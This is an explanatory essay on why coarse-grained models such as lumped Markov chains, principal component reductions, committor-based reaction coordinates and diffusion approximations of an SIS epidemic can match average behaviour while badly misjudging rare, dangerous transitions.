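# When Effective Descriptions of a System Hide Its Dangerous Behavior

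## Effective descriptions and their errors in rare states

An effective description is a model that predicts chosen features of a system from a few quantities and leaves out the rest of its detail. For example, an engineer who knows the temperature and pressure of a gas can work out how hard it will push on a piston without knowing where any molecule is. Climate models, banks' risk figures and summaries of an AI system's activity work similarly. People rely on them because nobody can follow every detail, and a few are usually enough. But a description can be accurate almost all the time and still be wrong in the rare states where the harm occurs, and its average accuracy may not reveal these errors.

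### From detailed states to summary states

*Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior* (Lebowitz, 2021) describes a gas in a box at two levels of detail. The detailed state $X$ lists the position and momentum of every particle, and a macroscopic system has something like $10^{20}$ particles or more. A much coarser description divides the box into cells, far fewer than there are particles, and records only the number of particles, the momentum and the energy in each cell. Infinitely many detailed states give the same record.

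Coarse-graining replaces many detailed states with one summary state. Formally, it is a map $\phi$ from the detailed states to a smaller set of summary states, so a system in detailed state $X$ has summary state $Z = \phi(X)$. Rosas (2025) points out in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* that $Z$ cannot change unless $X$ does, but $X$ can keep changing while $Z$ stays the same.

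An effective description of a gas works because the quantities people care about are sums over all the particles, and these sums are nearly the same for almost all detailed states. The exceptions are extremely rare. Lebowitz puts the ratio of states with every particle in the left half of the box to ordinary equilibrium states at around $2^{-N}$ for $N$ particles.

That exception would at least show up in the record of particles per cell, but another would not. *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019) describes a gas that starts in one half of a box and spreads until its density is roughly uniform. Reversing every particle's velocity at that moment leaves the density, temperature and pressure unchanged, but the particles then retrace their paths and crowd back into the half they came from. The macroscopic laws wrongly predict that the density will stay uniform,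 and the quantities they use do not distinguish this gas from an ordinary one.

### When a summary predicts its own future

A summary of a system predicts its own future when knowing the system's full state would not improve the forecast. The Ehrenfest model, a simplified textbook model of a gas that Rosas uses as a test case, has a summary that meets this standard exactly. The model has $n$ molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, with probability $q$, one molecule picked at random switches chamber. The summary is the number of molecules in the right-hand chamber, $k$, which has $n+1$ possible values, compared with $2^n$ for the full state that records which chamber each molecule is in. The count rises by one with probability $q(n-k)/n$ and falls by one with probability $qk/n$. These probabilities depend only on $k$, so knowing which molecules are in the right-hand chamber would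 not improve the forecast.

The general condition is lumpability. It applies to Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the present one, through fixed probabilities. Sort the detailed states into groups. The chain is lumpable if any two states $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the same group have the same chance of moving to each group $B_j$:

$$\Pr(W_{t+1}\in B_j \mid W_t=m_1)=\Pr(W_{t+1}\in B_j \mid W_t=m_2).$$

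*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates an effective description with the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day brings sun, rain or snow. Rainy and snowy days have the same chance of giving way to sun, so a forecaster can merge them into "bad weather" and lose nothing. If snow tended to last longer than rain, the chance of bad weather clearing would depend on which kind it was, and the forecaster would need to know.

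*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) notes that when the condition holds, the summary gives the exact probability of each group at every later time, from any starting distribution. Lumpability must hold for every detailed state in a group, including the rare ones, so coarse-graining does not by itself hide rare events. For example, the Ehrenfest count with 40 molecules correctly predicts that all of them will be in the right-hand chamber at about one step in a trillion.

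The Ehrenfest count works because the molecules are interchangeable, and a single molecule that behaved differently would spoil it. Few real systems are so uniform. Most effective descriptions rely instead on a separation of scales, meaning that the discarded detail is so much faster or smaller than the retained quantities that its effect averages out. Legoll and Lelièvre (2009), in *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations*, explain how this helps in simulating molecules. A summary variable generally has memory, in that its past helps to predict its future, because the past carries information about the hidden detail. If the detail settles down quickly enough, that information soon goes out of date and a modeller can neglect it. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, ask when the same holds inside neural networks,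 and propose to borrow tools from renormalization, the physicists' method of describing a system at successively coarser scales.

Hilder and Sharma (2022), in *Quantitative coarse-graining of Markov chains*, show how such an approximation works. Each detailed state $x_1$ in a group $y_1$ has its own rate $L(x_1,x_2)$ of jumping to a state $x_2$ in another group $y_2$. The effective description replaces all these with one average rate, weighting each detailed state by its long-run share $\rho(x_1 \mid y_1)$ of the group:

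$$N(y_1,y_2)=\sum_{x_1\in y_1,\; x_2\in y_2} L(x_1,x_2)\,\rho(x_1\mid y_1).$$

They prove that the gap between the true and the effective probabilities, over a fixed period, is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the fast time scale to the slow one. This guarantee is limited because it weakens as the period grows longer and because the gap is measured as an average over states.

Suppose that one in ten thousand of a machine's normal-looking detailed states leads to a breakdown at the next step with probability 0.5, and that the others never do. The averaged description gives a breakdown probability of 0.00005 at every step. If the hidden detail reshuffles quickly, this predicts the yearly number of breakdowns correctly. But in the rare state where a warning would be useful, the true probability is 0.5 and the description still gives 0.00005.

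### Three different faults

A description can go wrong in a rare state because it leaves out a variable it needs. In the reversed gas example, two detailed states have the same summary but different futures, and no amount of data about the summary can distinguish them. The description would also have to include the fine coordination among the velocities.

Sometimes an effective description includes the right variable but gets its dynamics wrong. Legoll and Lelièvre discuss molecules that stay in one energy well for a long time before moving to another. A curve called the free energy determines what share of its time the molecule spends at each value of the summary variable. It doesn't determine how quickly the molecule changes wells, though practitioners often use it to judge that too. In a film of the molecule played at double speed, the molecule spends the same fraction of the film in each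 well, but each stay is half as long. A model can therefore match all the equilibrium averages and still give a wrong estimate of how soon the system will leave a safe state.

In other cases the variables and the form of the model are adequate, but the fitting put almost no weight on the states that matter. Chen, Görlich and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clean example in *Enhanced Sampling for Efficient Learning of Coarse-Grained Machine Learning Potentials*. They simulated capped alanine, a small molecule, in water, and trained a neural network to describe it by its ten heavy atoms, without the hydrogens or the water. They trained the network by force matching, a least-squares fit to the forces in the detailed simulation. Half a microsecond of ordinary simulation rarely reached one of the molecule's metastable states (states that persist until a rare fluctuation ends them), and the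 trained model gave that state a probability of nearly zero.

Then they kept the network, the settings and the number of samples the same and changed only the data. They added an artificial push along two of the molecule's angles to make the simulation visit the neglected regions, then recomputed the forces without the push. The push changes how often each summary state appears but not the mix of detailed states within it, so the correct answer for the fit stays the same. Ten nanoseconds of strongly pushed simulation were enough to recover the missing state.

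When the training sets were small, the ordinary data gave the lower mean squared error in the free energy because they covered the common state more densely, so average scores can mislead. The remedy also requires knowing which variables to push. Chen and colleagues knew the right angles for their molecule, but they acknowledge that the right variables are hard to find for more complex ones.

### How much an average error rate leaves open

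Suppose a description errs with overall probability $e$ under the typical distribution, meaning the ordinary conditions in which people fit and test it. Let the dangerous states have probability $p$ under the same distribution. Write $c$ for the conditional error, the error rate counted only over the dangerous states, and $r$ for the error rate over everything else. Then

$$e = p\,c + (1-p)\,r .$$

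Since $r$ cannot be negative, $p\,c$ is at most $e$, so $c$ is at most $e/p$. As a probability it is also at most 1. Hence

$$c \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{e}{p}\right).$$

No tighter limit follows from $e$ and $p$ alone. If errors are rarer than dangerous states, all of them may occur in dangerous states. If errors are more common, they may occur in every dangerous state and in some harmless ones.

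A description that is wrong in only 0.1% of cases can still be wrong in every dangerous one. If dangerous states make up 0.01% of cases, a million cases contain 1,000 errors and 100 dangerous states, and all 100 may be among the errors. Let $e$ be the average error rate and $p$ the share of cases that are dangerous. To guarantee from the average alone that the description is wrong in at most 10% of dangerous states, $e/p$ must be at most 0.1. Here that limits $e$ to 0.001%, or ten errors in a million cases, which is a hundredth of the original rate.

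Testing to that standard takes about 300,000 random cases without a single error, enough to show with 95% confidence that the overall error rate is below 0.001%. A tester who could draw dangerous cases directly would need only 29 without an error to support the same 10% limit. In a sense these are the same test, since 300,000 random cases contain about 30 dangerous ones and the rest provide almost no information about the error rate in dangerous cases.

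The inequality gives only the worst case. If errors were unrelated to danger, the conditional error in the example would be 0.1%, the same as in other states. We cannot tell from the average error whether errors are unrelated to danger or concentrated in dangerous states.

### Why the usual ways of fitting allow this

Least-squares fitting minimizes the mean squared error, which splits, like the error rate, into $p$ times the mean squared error in the dangerous states plus $1-p$ times the mean squared error elsewhere. If $p$ is 0.01%, a change to the fit that lowers the mean squared error in ordinary states by one unit reduces the overall error even if it raises the mean squared error in dangerous states by 9,000 units. The root-mean-square error in the dangerous states can be up to $1/\sqrt{p}$ times the overall root-mean-square error, or 100 times in this example.

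Likelihood fitting looks safer, because it punishes a model heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that happens. But it too takes an average. With plenty of data it minimizes the relative entropy

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ the model's. Each state's term carries the weight $P(x)$. A relative entropy of 0.001 is the price of modelling a fair coin as one that lands heads 52.2% of the time, which most people would call a good fit. The same 0.001 leaves room for a model that understates a one-in-ten-thousand state by a factor of nearly 60,000: that state contributes $0.0001 \times \ln 60{,}000$, or about 0.0011, and the slight overstatement of everything else takes 0.0001 back. With limited data matters are worse. In 5,000 random observations such a state fails to appear about 61% of the time, and the likelihood then has no term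 for it at all.

A cleverer score does not remove the difficulty. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, consider every "proper" scoring rule, that is, every rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. Let the truth be $G$, and let the forecast be $G$ with a small share $\lambda$ of some other distribution $F$ mixed in. Writing $\bar S(A,B)$ for the expected score of forecast $A$ when the truth is $B$, with lower scores better, they show that the forecast's expected score is worse than the best possible one by at most

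$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\bigl(\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\bigr).$$

This goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. Yet if $F$ has a much heavier tail than $G$, the mixture does too, for any $\lambda > 0$. So a forecast can score arbitrarily close to the best possible while getting the far tail completely wrong.

The theorem concerns the far end of a distribution, beyond any fixed threshold, so errors in some rare states can still be reduced. If people can identify the region that worries them, they can collect more data there or give it more weight, as Chen and colleagues did.

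### Rare, hidden and dangerous states

Despite these errors, there is often no alternative to using a summary. Rosas calculates how long a supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would take to track an Ehrenfest gas from noisy measurements. With the full detail, updating the probabilities once takes about fourteen days for 40 molecules and some forty thousand years for 50. With the count alone, it takes a few femtoseconds.

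Very often the low-level detail of a system does not matter. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a computer executing c = a + b, where the result depends on the values of a and b, not on the condition of the electrons in the transistors. But the choice of summary of the system matters a good deal. Rosas and colleagues stored three letters, in all their rotations and reflections, in networks of 400 artificial neurons. They found that groupings based on the system's symmetries predicted their own future much better than random groupings of the same size.

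Whether a feature of a system is missing from a summary, whether it is rare and whether it is harmful are three separate questions. For example, suppose a steel gas cylinder has a thermometer and a pressure gauge. A pressure far above the cylinder's rating is rare and dangerous, but the gauge shows it. The arrangement of the molecules never shows on either instrument, and it is harmless. A crack in the steel doesn't show on them either, but it is dangerous, and in a badly kept stock of old cylinders it may not be rare. Lucarini, Faranda and colleagues (2016) make a related point in *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems*: people call events "extreme" when they are very large, very rare or abnormal in their impact, and these meanings overlap but are not equivalent.

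The inequality assumes only that the dangerous states are rare. Whether a description fails in those states depends on how they relate to the detail it omits and the data it was based on. This is sometimes a matter of chance, but not when something optimizes against the description, because optimization can push failures into the omitted detail.

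## Discarded variables that control a rare transition

A common way to simplify a system is to keep the quantities that vary most and discard the rest. This usually reproduces the system's ordinary behavior well, but a variable that contributes almost nothing to ordinary variation can still determine whether the system changes state.

Suppose a system has two variables. The first, $x$, fluctuates around zero with variance 100. The second, $y$, switches between two states, one near $+1$ and one near $-1$, and spends half its time in each, so its variance is about 1. An analyst who keeps only $x$ retains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but loses every change of state, because they all happen in $y$.

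A switch that is rarely in its second position varies even less. If $y$ spends a fraction $p$ of its time near $-1$, the switching contributes a variance of $4p(1-p)$. For $p = 0.0001$, that is 0.0004, about four millionths of the total variance. The rarer a state is, the less variance it adds to the variable that marks it, and the more likely an analyst is to drop that variable.

### Where principal component analysis loses the variable

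Principal component analysis is the standard method for reductions of this kind, and climate scientists, fluid dynamicists and people who study the insides of neural networks all use it. It starts from observations $z_1,\dots,z_T$, each a list of the system's variables with their averages subtracted, and computes the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t z_t^{\top}.$$

The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of this matrix are the principal components. They are perpendicular directions in the space of variables, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along $v_i$. The analyst ranks the components from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Every observation is a sum of components, $z=\sum_i a_i v_i$, and the reduced description cuts this sum short after $m$ terms:

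$$\hat z=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i .$$

This cut removes the transition. If $x$ and $y$ are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix in the example is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so the components are $x$ and $y$ themselves. Keeping only $x$ fixes $y$ at its average, zero. The reduced system therefore always stays between the two states, where the full system almost never is.

The earlier steps give no warning because the covariance matrix is an average that ignores the order of the observations. Shuffling them would leave the components unchanged, so the method cannot take into account that one variable always moves shortly before something else happens.

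The 99% also depends on the units. If the analyst measured $y$ in units a hundred times smaller, its variance would be about 10,000, and the same procedure would keep $y$ and drop $x$. Many analysts avoid this by scaling every variable to variance 1, but that only puts $y$ level with all the others. In a fluid there is less freedom to choose, since the components are all velocities and their squares add up to the kinetic energy. Fluid dynamicists therefore tend to rank components by energy. (Physicists meet a related problem in "dangerously irrelevant" variables, whose influence shrinks at larger scales but which they still cannot set to zero.)

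### Reduced models of fluids and waves

Fluid dynamicists usually substitute the shortened sum into the equations of motion to get a smaller set of equations for the retained components. *Data-assisted reduced-order modeling of extreme events in complex dynamical systems* (Wan, Vlachas and colleagues, 2018) does this for a very simple model of the atmosphere with six variables, in which the air alternates irregularly between a flow along the lines of latitude and a "blocked" flow.

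The first five components kept 99.6% of the variance, and the five-component model gave respectable short-term forecasts. In the long run, though, it settled into an unchanging state, which the full model never does. Dropping the remaining 0.4% of the variance had removed the regime changes. Wan and colleagues explain that a component that is small on average can still strongly affect the larger ones, for example by passing energy between them.

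They also studied a two-dimensional fluid driven by a steady force, in which the rate of energy loss occasionally surges. Shortly before a surge, one wave-like component passes a large amount of energy to another. Earlier work had identified these two and a third component linked to them as the best ones to watch, although they are not simply the three with the most energy. Together they carry 59% of the energy, but a model of these three alone failed to reproduce the fluid's behavior. A reduced model can therefore fail even when it keeps the components that trigger the rare event.

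In ocean waves the trigger can be very small. Cousins and Sapsis (2018), in *Quantification and prediction of extreme events in a one-dimensional nonlinear dispersive wave*, simulated an equation whose waves travel at the speeds of deep-water waves. Ordinary waves with random phases sometimes pile up energy in one narrow place. If enough collects there, an instability turns it into an extreme wave. On a calm background and without damping, the energy needed is proportional to the square root of the width $L$ of the patch:

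$$E_{\text{crit}}(L)=\sqrt{L}\;E_{\text{crit}}(1).$$

A patch one-sixteenth as wide thus needs only a quarter of the energy, though damping destroys patches that are too narrow. Cousins and Sapsis argue that standard reduction methods will most likely miss the essential dynamics, because the extreme events carry little energy compared with the waves that fill the domain. They instead described the waves using localized components of about the critical width, and used these to predict extreme waves before the instability set in.

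### The reaction coordinate and the committor

If variance is the wrong criterion, we need another way to tell which variables matter to a transition. Chemists who simulate molecules have worked on this problem for decades. They use the term "reaction coordinate" for a variable, or a combination of a few, that measures a transition's progress. For a pair of oppositely charged ions separating in water, the obvious candidate is the distance between them.

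To judge a candidate they use the committor. Let $A$ be the state the system starts in and $B$ the state it may move to. The committor of a configuration $s$ is the probability that a system starting from $s$ reaches $B$ before it returns to $A$:

$$q(s)=\Pr(\text{reach } B \text{ before } A \mid \text{start at } s).$$

The committor is near 0 deep inside $A$ and near 1 deep inside $B$. Configurations with a committor of one half are transition states. Bolhuis (2008) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by the chemist Lars Onsager.

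The committor is in one sense the perfect reaction coordinate, since nothing else about the configuration would improve the forecast of where the system goes next. But Bolhuis and Dellago (2015), in *Practical and conceptual path sampling issues*, point out that it gives little physical insight, because it depends on the position of every atom. They want a good approximation to it in terms of a few variables that a chemist can interpret. This requirement resembles lumpability, but it only has to hold for predicting which state comes next.

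### The committor test

The test grew out of transition path sampling, which David Chandler and coworkers, including Bolhuis and Dellago, developed in the late 1990s to study rare transitions without first guessing the reaction coordinate. The method starts from one trajectory that connects $A$ to $B$, picks a point on it, changes the velocities slightly and runs the simulation forward and backward from there. If the new trajectory also connects the two states, the method adds it to the collection. Computing time therefore goes to the transitions instead of the long waits between them.

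Geissler, Dellago and Chandler introduced the committor test in 1999, in their study of ion pairs. To test a candidate coordinate, a researcher finds its value at the top of the supposed barrier between $A$ and $B$ and collects many configurations that share this value. From each one, the researcher starts many short trajectories with random velocities and measures the fraction that reach $B$ before $A$.

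If these fractions cluster near one half, the coordinate describes the transition well. If most are near 0 or 1, most of the configurations had already committed to one state or the other, and some variable outside the coordinate determined which. Bolhuis and Dellago note that intermediate results, such as a flat spread of values, are also possible. Even a perfect coordinate would show some scatter, because with 100 trajectories per configuration, each estimate of one half has a standard error of 0.05.

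In the two-variable example, an analyst who mistook $x$ for the reaction coordinate might collect configurations with $x=0$. About half would have $y$ near $+1$ and half would have $y$ near $-1$, so nearly all the committors would be close to 0 or 1. Their average would still be one half, as it would be for a perfect coordinate, so the analyst would have to look at the whole distribution to detect the mistake.

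Geissler and colleagues found that the separation of an ion pair depends on the arrangement of the surrounding water as well as the distance between the ions. The transition states covered a broad range of distances, so no single distance marked the point of separation. A standard calculation based on distance alone predicted that a pair would last about 3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but pairs in the simulations lasted about 20 because of energy barriers to rearranging the water, which the calculation ignored. Researchers later disagreed about whether only the nearest layer of water matters or more distant layers too.

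The standard calculation, transition state theory, assumes that a system that reaches the top of the barrier goes on to the other side. With a poor coordinate, many trajectories cross the supposed top and come back. Bolhuis and Dellago warn that the correction for this can easily be a factor of a thousand. Recrossing can also be part of the real dynamics. In *Transmission coefficients, committors, and solvent coordinates in ion-pair dissociation*, Mullen, Shea and Peters (2014) note that trajectories of real reactions in solution often recross, and they recommend improving the coordinate first to separate its faults from the real dynamics.

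In another example from Bolhuis, a liquid starts to freeze. The growing clusters at the transition may be small and well structured or big and poorly structured, so the number of particles in a cluster, which seems the natural coordinate, is not enough to identify the transition.

A researcher has to repeat the test for each new candidate variable. Later methods avoid this by fitting a model of the committor to the trajectories already collected, but most still start from a list of variables that somebody thought of. Positions are not always enough either. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* explains that when a molecule crosses a steep barrier quickly, the outcome can also depend on the atoms' velocities. A summary of positions would miss this, as the density of the reversed gas did.

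### Putting the discarded variable back as memory

The strongest reason to doubt that reduced models must miss rare transitions is that a summary's memory can often make up for a discarded variable. Suppose a modeler keeps $u$ and discards $v$, which follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-b\,v+c\,u+f(t),$$

where $b$ is the rate at which $v$ decays, $c$ is the strength of $u$'s influence on it, and $f$ is a random disturbance. Once the effect of the starting value has died away, the solution is

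$$v(t)=\int_{-\infty}^{t}e^{-b(t-s)}\bigl[c\,u(s)+f(s)\bigr]\,ds .$$

The modeler can substitute this for $v$ in the equation for $u$. The substitution loses nothing, but it adds a memory term that depends on past values of $u$ and of the disturbance, with weights that fade over a time of about $1/b$. A very large $b$ separates the time scales enough for the modeler to neglect the memory.

Wan and colleagues kept the reduced equations and trained a recurrent neural network to supply what they left out, using past values of the retained variables. A recurrent network carries information forward from step to step. In the atmospheric model, it needed only one memory unit to restore the irregular changes of regime.

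In the driven fluid, adding the network reduced the three-component model's forecast errors by 88%, 86% and 95% for the three components. Even with the network, errors were about five times larger in rare events than in ordinary conditions. Wan and colleagues also trained a network without any equations. It did about as well as the combined model in ordinary conditions but noticeably worse in rare events, where it had few examples to learn from and no equations to compensate.

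Chekroun, Liu and McWilliams (2024), in *Non-Markovian Reduced Models to Unravel Transitions in Non-equilibrium Systems*, used the history of the disturbance instead. ("Non-Markovian" means that the future depends on more than the present state.) Their main test was an equation for a one-dimensional material that can be in either of two phases. They described the material as a sum of waves, kept the four longest and discarded the rest. Random noise acted only on discarded waves, the fifth to eighth longest.

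Every run began with all the waves at zero. Noise entered only through the short waves, so a model that cut them off would have stayed at zero forever. In the full model, the noise gradually spread to the long waves, and after 40 time units the material had usually settled into a pattern with both phases present. In rare cases it ended up entirely in one phase. During the first ten time units of both a typical and a rare run, the four retained waves held less than 1% of the energy. Chekroun and colleagues found that the spatial pattern of the short waves in this period, not their energy, controlled which outcome followed.

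The reduced model gave each discarded wave a memory of its past noise, and the length of that memory was tuned on a single typical run. Even though that run had no rare outcome, the model reproduced the distribution of outcomes well across a million new noise sequences. It produced the rare outcomes too, but less often than the full model did.

In a second test, Chekroun and colleagues modeled a system with two stable states and sudden random jumps, keeping only its first component. That component had nearly the same value at two moments, 3.92 and 3.89, but the full patterns at those moments were dramatically different. The jumps acted on two other components, which hold less than 1% of the energy when the system is undisturbed. When the one-component model included the history of past jumps, it reproduced the changes of state across 100,000 new runs, though it somewhat exaggerated the largest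 swings.

These results show that a reduced model can reproduce rare events, but the results depend on favorable conditions. Chekroun and colleagues had the full equations, knew which components the noise acted on, and fed the noise itself into the reduced model. Someone observing a real system can rarely do that. The history of the retained variables is easier to get, but it helps only if the discarded variable affects them before the transition. If $x$ and $y$ in the opening example are fully independent, even a perfect record of $x$ contains no information about $y$.

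### Choosing variables by the transition they predict

Another reply is to fit the reduced description to the transition from the start. *Learning forecasts of rare stratospheric transitions from short simulations* (Finkel, Webber and colleagues, 2021) does this for sudden stratospheric warmings. In these events, which happen about once every two winters, the ring of strong winds around the North Pole breaks down, which shifts surface weather patterns for months.

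The simplified model has 75 variables, which describe the wind and a large atmospheric wave at 25 heights. Small random pushes to the wind, of about 1 meter per second per day, occasionally moved the model from a strong vortex to a weak one. The model is in the strong state $A$ when the wind at an altitude of 30 kilometers is at least 53.8 meters per second, and in the weak state $B$ when that wind is at most 1.75 meters per second.

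Estimating the committor directly would mean simulating many rare transitions from beginning to end. Finkel and colleagues used short simulations, which didn't have to contain a whole transition. This works because the committor of a state is the average committor of the places where short runs from it end:

$$q(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(S_\tau)\mid S_0=s\bigr],$$

with $q=0$ in $A$, $q=1$ in $B$, and each run stopping if it enters either. If half the runs from a state end where the committor is 0.2 and half where it is 0.6, the committor of that state is 0.4. A grid with ten values for each of 75 variables would have $10^{75}$ points, far too many to solve for. They therefore approximated $q$ by a sum of simpler functions based on the simulation data.

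They then looked for a few physical variables that predicted the committor well. The wind near 20 kilometers predicted the event better than the wind at 30 kilometers, even though they had defined the event by the wind at 30.

The model is highly idealized, and Finkel and colleagues set the strength of the random pushes partly for convenience, because much weaker pushes made transitions very rare and much stronger ones blurred the two states together. The 20-kilometer result may not carry over exactly to the real atmosphere. The approach also requires somebody to define $A$ and $B$ in advance, so it cannot identify the variables that control a kind of failure nobody has described.

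## Approximations that fit normal fluctuations but misjudge escape

An approximation can keep every variable that matters and still misjudge a rare transition because it gets the dynamics slightly wrong. The usual approximations for random processes reproduce the ordinary fluctuations of a population or a chemical reaction very well, but their estimates of how long the system will stay in its usual state can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. A simple infection model shows where the error comes from, because it also has an exact solution.

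### An infection in a population of 1,000

In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), people who recover can catch the infection again at once. Of $N$ people, $n$ are infected. Each recovers at rate 1, so the unit of time is the average length of one infection. Each would infect others at rate $L$ if everybody else were susceptible, but the rate falls as the infection spreads. The number infected therefore moves up or down by one, at the rates

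$$\lambda_n = L\,n\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\quad\text{(up)},\qquad \mu_n = n\quad\text{(down)}.$$

If $L$ is above 1, the model's threshold, the two rates balance at $n = N(1-1/L)$, which is 500 people for $N = 1{,}000$ and $L = 2$. A model that tracks only averages would stay there forever. In the random model, this endemic state is metastable. The number infected fluctuates around 500 until a very unlikely run of recoveries brings it to zero, where it stays because nobody is left to pass the infection on.

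### The diffusion approximation

The diffusion approximation replaces the jumps with continuous random motion. During a short time $dt$ the number infected changes by $(\lambda_n-\mu_n)\,dt$ on average, with variance $(\lambda_n+\mu_n)\,dt$. The approximation keeps this mean and variance and discards everything else about the step. Writing $x = n/N$ for the infected share, the probability density $P(x,t)$ then obeys a Fokker-Planck equation:

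$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[f P\bigr]+\frac{1}{2N}\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}\bigl[g^2 P\bigr],\qquad f = Lx(1-x)-x,\quad g^2 = Lx(1-x)+x .$$

Here $f$ is the drift and $g^2$ sets the strength of the noise. Scientists like such equations because they are usually much easier to solve than the jump process.

The approximation works well near equilibrium. Both models give about 500 infected, with a variance of $N/L$, also 500, and a standard deviation of about 22. In both, the number infected stays between about 455 and 545 95% of the time. Someone with years of ordinary case counts would have no reason to prefer one model to the other.

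As the population grows, the diffusion provably converges to the jump process over any fixed period. Clancy and Tjia (2017), in *Approximating time to extinction for endemic infection models*, point out that this result does not cover extinction, because the mean extinction time grows without limit as the population does.

### Extinction times

The infection dies out when the last infected person recovers, which happens at rate 1. The mean extinction time from the endemic state is therefore one divided by the probability that exactly one person is infected.

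To find that probability, compare neighboring values of $n$. While the infection persists, the number rises from $n$ to $n+1$ about as often as it falls back. So $n+1$ is more probable than $n$ by a factor of roughly $\rho = L(1-n/N)$, the ratio of new infections to recoveries. Multiplying these factors all the way from one case up to equilibrium gives about $e^{NS}$, where

$$S=\int_0^{1-1/L}\ln\bigl[L(1-x)\bigr]\,dx=\ln L-1+\frac{1}{L}.$$

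In the diffusion approximation, $2(\rho-1)/(\rho+1)$ takes the place of $\ln\rho$, and the exponent becomes

$$S_{\text{diff}}=\frac{2(L-1)}{L}-\frac{4}{L}\ln\frac{L+1}{2}.$$

For $\rho$ near 1, the two expressions are almost equal. With $L=2$, $\rho$ stays between 0.91 and 1.09 within two standard deviations of equilibrium, where the expressions differ by less than 0.0001. When only a few people are infected, $\rho$ is close to 2, and the expressions are 0.693 and 0.667. The difference averages about 0.008 per step on the way down to extinction, so over 500 steps it adds up to an error of about 4 in the logarithm of the extinction time.

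Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, derive the full formulas for large populations, including the prefactors that multiply the exponentials:

$$\tau\approx\frac{L}{(L-1)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N}}\;e^{NS},\qquad \tau_{\text{diff}}\approx\frac{L+1}{2\sqrt L}\cdot\frac{L}{(L-1)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N}}\;e^{NS_{\text{diff}}}.$$

For a population of 1,000 they give these results:

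| $L$ | Infected at equilibrium | $S$, exact | $S$, diffusion | Diffusion time too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91 | 0.004401 | 0.004399 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 333 | 0.0721 | 0.0716 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.1931 | 0.1891 | 56 |
| 3 | 667 | 0.4319 | 0.4091 | 7 billion |

Doering and colleagues report a factor of about ten million for $N=1{,}000$ but don't state $L$ in that sentence. Their formulas give that factor at $L\approx2.7$, so it matches neither of the last two rows.

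### Large deviations

The general theory of such errors is large deviation theory, which studies probabilities that shrink exponentially as a system grows. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, presents the branch that deals with escape from stable states. For a population of size $N$, its basic statement about a rare event $A$ is

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\ln \Pr(A)=-I_A .$$

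The number $I_A$ measures how unlikely the event is. To escape, a system has to move against its own drift for some time, and each stretch of that movement makes the path less likely. When $N$ is large, one path to the event is so much more likely than the others that it alone determines the exponent. For extinction of the infection, $I_A = S$.

Because $N$ multiplies the exponent, a small relative error in the exponent becomes a huge error in the probability. At $L=2$ the diffusion exponent is only 2% too small, but this makes the extinction time too short by a factor of 1.4 in a population of 100 and by a factor of about $5\times10^{17}$ in a population of 10,000. As the population grows, the diffusion approximation, which smooths over individual people, becomes more accurate near equilibrium but less accurate for extinction.

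The mean and variance of a step are enough to describe fluctuations of ordinary size, because the sum of many small independent steps is nearly normally distributed, whatever their other properties. A run of recoveries long enough to end the epidemic is a much larger fluctuation, and its probability depends on the whole distribution of the steps. *Optimal Fluctuations for Nonlinear Chemical Reaction Systems with General Rate Law* (2025) makes the same point about chemical reactions, where the jump process and its diffusion approximation have different cost functions.

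How quickly a system recovers from small disturbances can also be a misleading guide to where it spends most of its time. Yan simulated a resource and its consumers, a system with two stable states. The system recovered about twice as fast in one state as in the other, but it spent 64% of its time near the state with the slower recovery.

The approximation is reliable just above the threshold. Doering and colleagues show that the two extinction times agree, up to a factor of order one, if the infected share at equilibrium is no larger than about $N^{-1/3}$. For 1,000 people this share is a tenth, which corresponds to $L\approx1.1$. An earlier study of a similar population model seemed to confirm the diffusion approximation numerically, but all its cases were near the threshold. This mistake is easy to make because extinctions are too rare to simulate except near the threshold or in small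 populations, where the approximation tends to work.

Clancy and Tjia discuss a 2014 study that used a diffusion approximation to estimate how long a dangerous strain of *E. coli* would persist in a herd of about 100 cattle carrying some $10^{11}$ bacterial units. The estimates ranged from a month to 40 years. Times that short suggest an infection near the threshold, where the approximation is more reliable, but the large number of bacteria makes it less reliable. The exact calculation was too large to do, and Clancy and Tjia conclude that nobody could have real confidence in the result.

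In practice, this error hardly matters for the infection with $L=2$ and 1,000 people. The exact mean extinction time is about $10^{83}$ infection lengths and the diffusion approximation gives about $2\times10^{81}$, but no decision could depend on the difference. At $L=2$, the error reaches a factor of two only when the mean extinction time is around $10^{15}$ infection lengths. The error matters sooner for more contagious infections, because the diffusion exponent cannot exceed 2, while the true exponent keeps growing with $L$. Very long waiting times also matter when a system has many copies, such as the cells of a computer memory.

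### Which way the error points

The diffusion approximation overestimates the chance of extinction. For an endangered species, which similar models describe, this would exaggerate the danger, so a bad approximation isn't always falsely reassuring. But the same error is too optimistic for a health official waiting for a disease to disappear.

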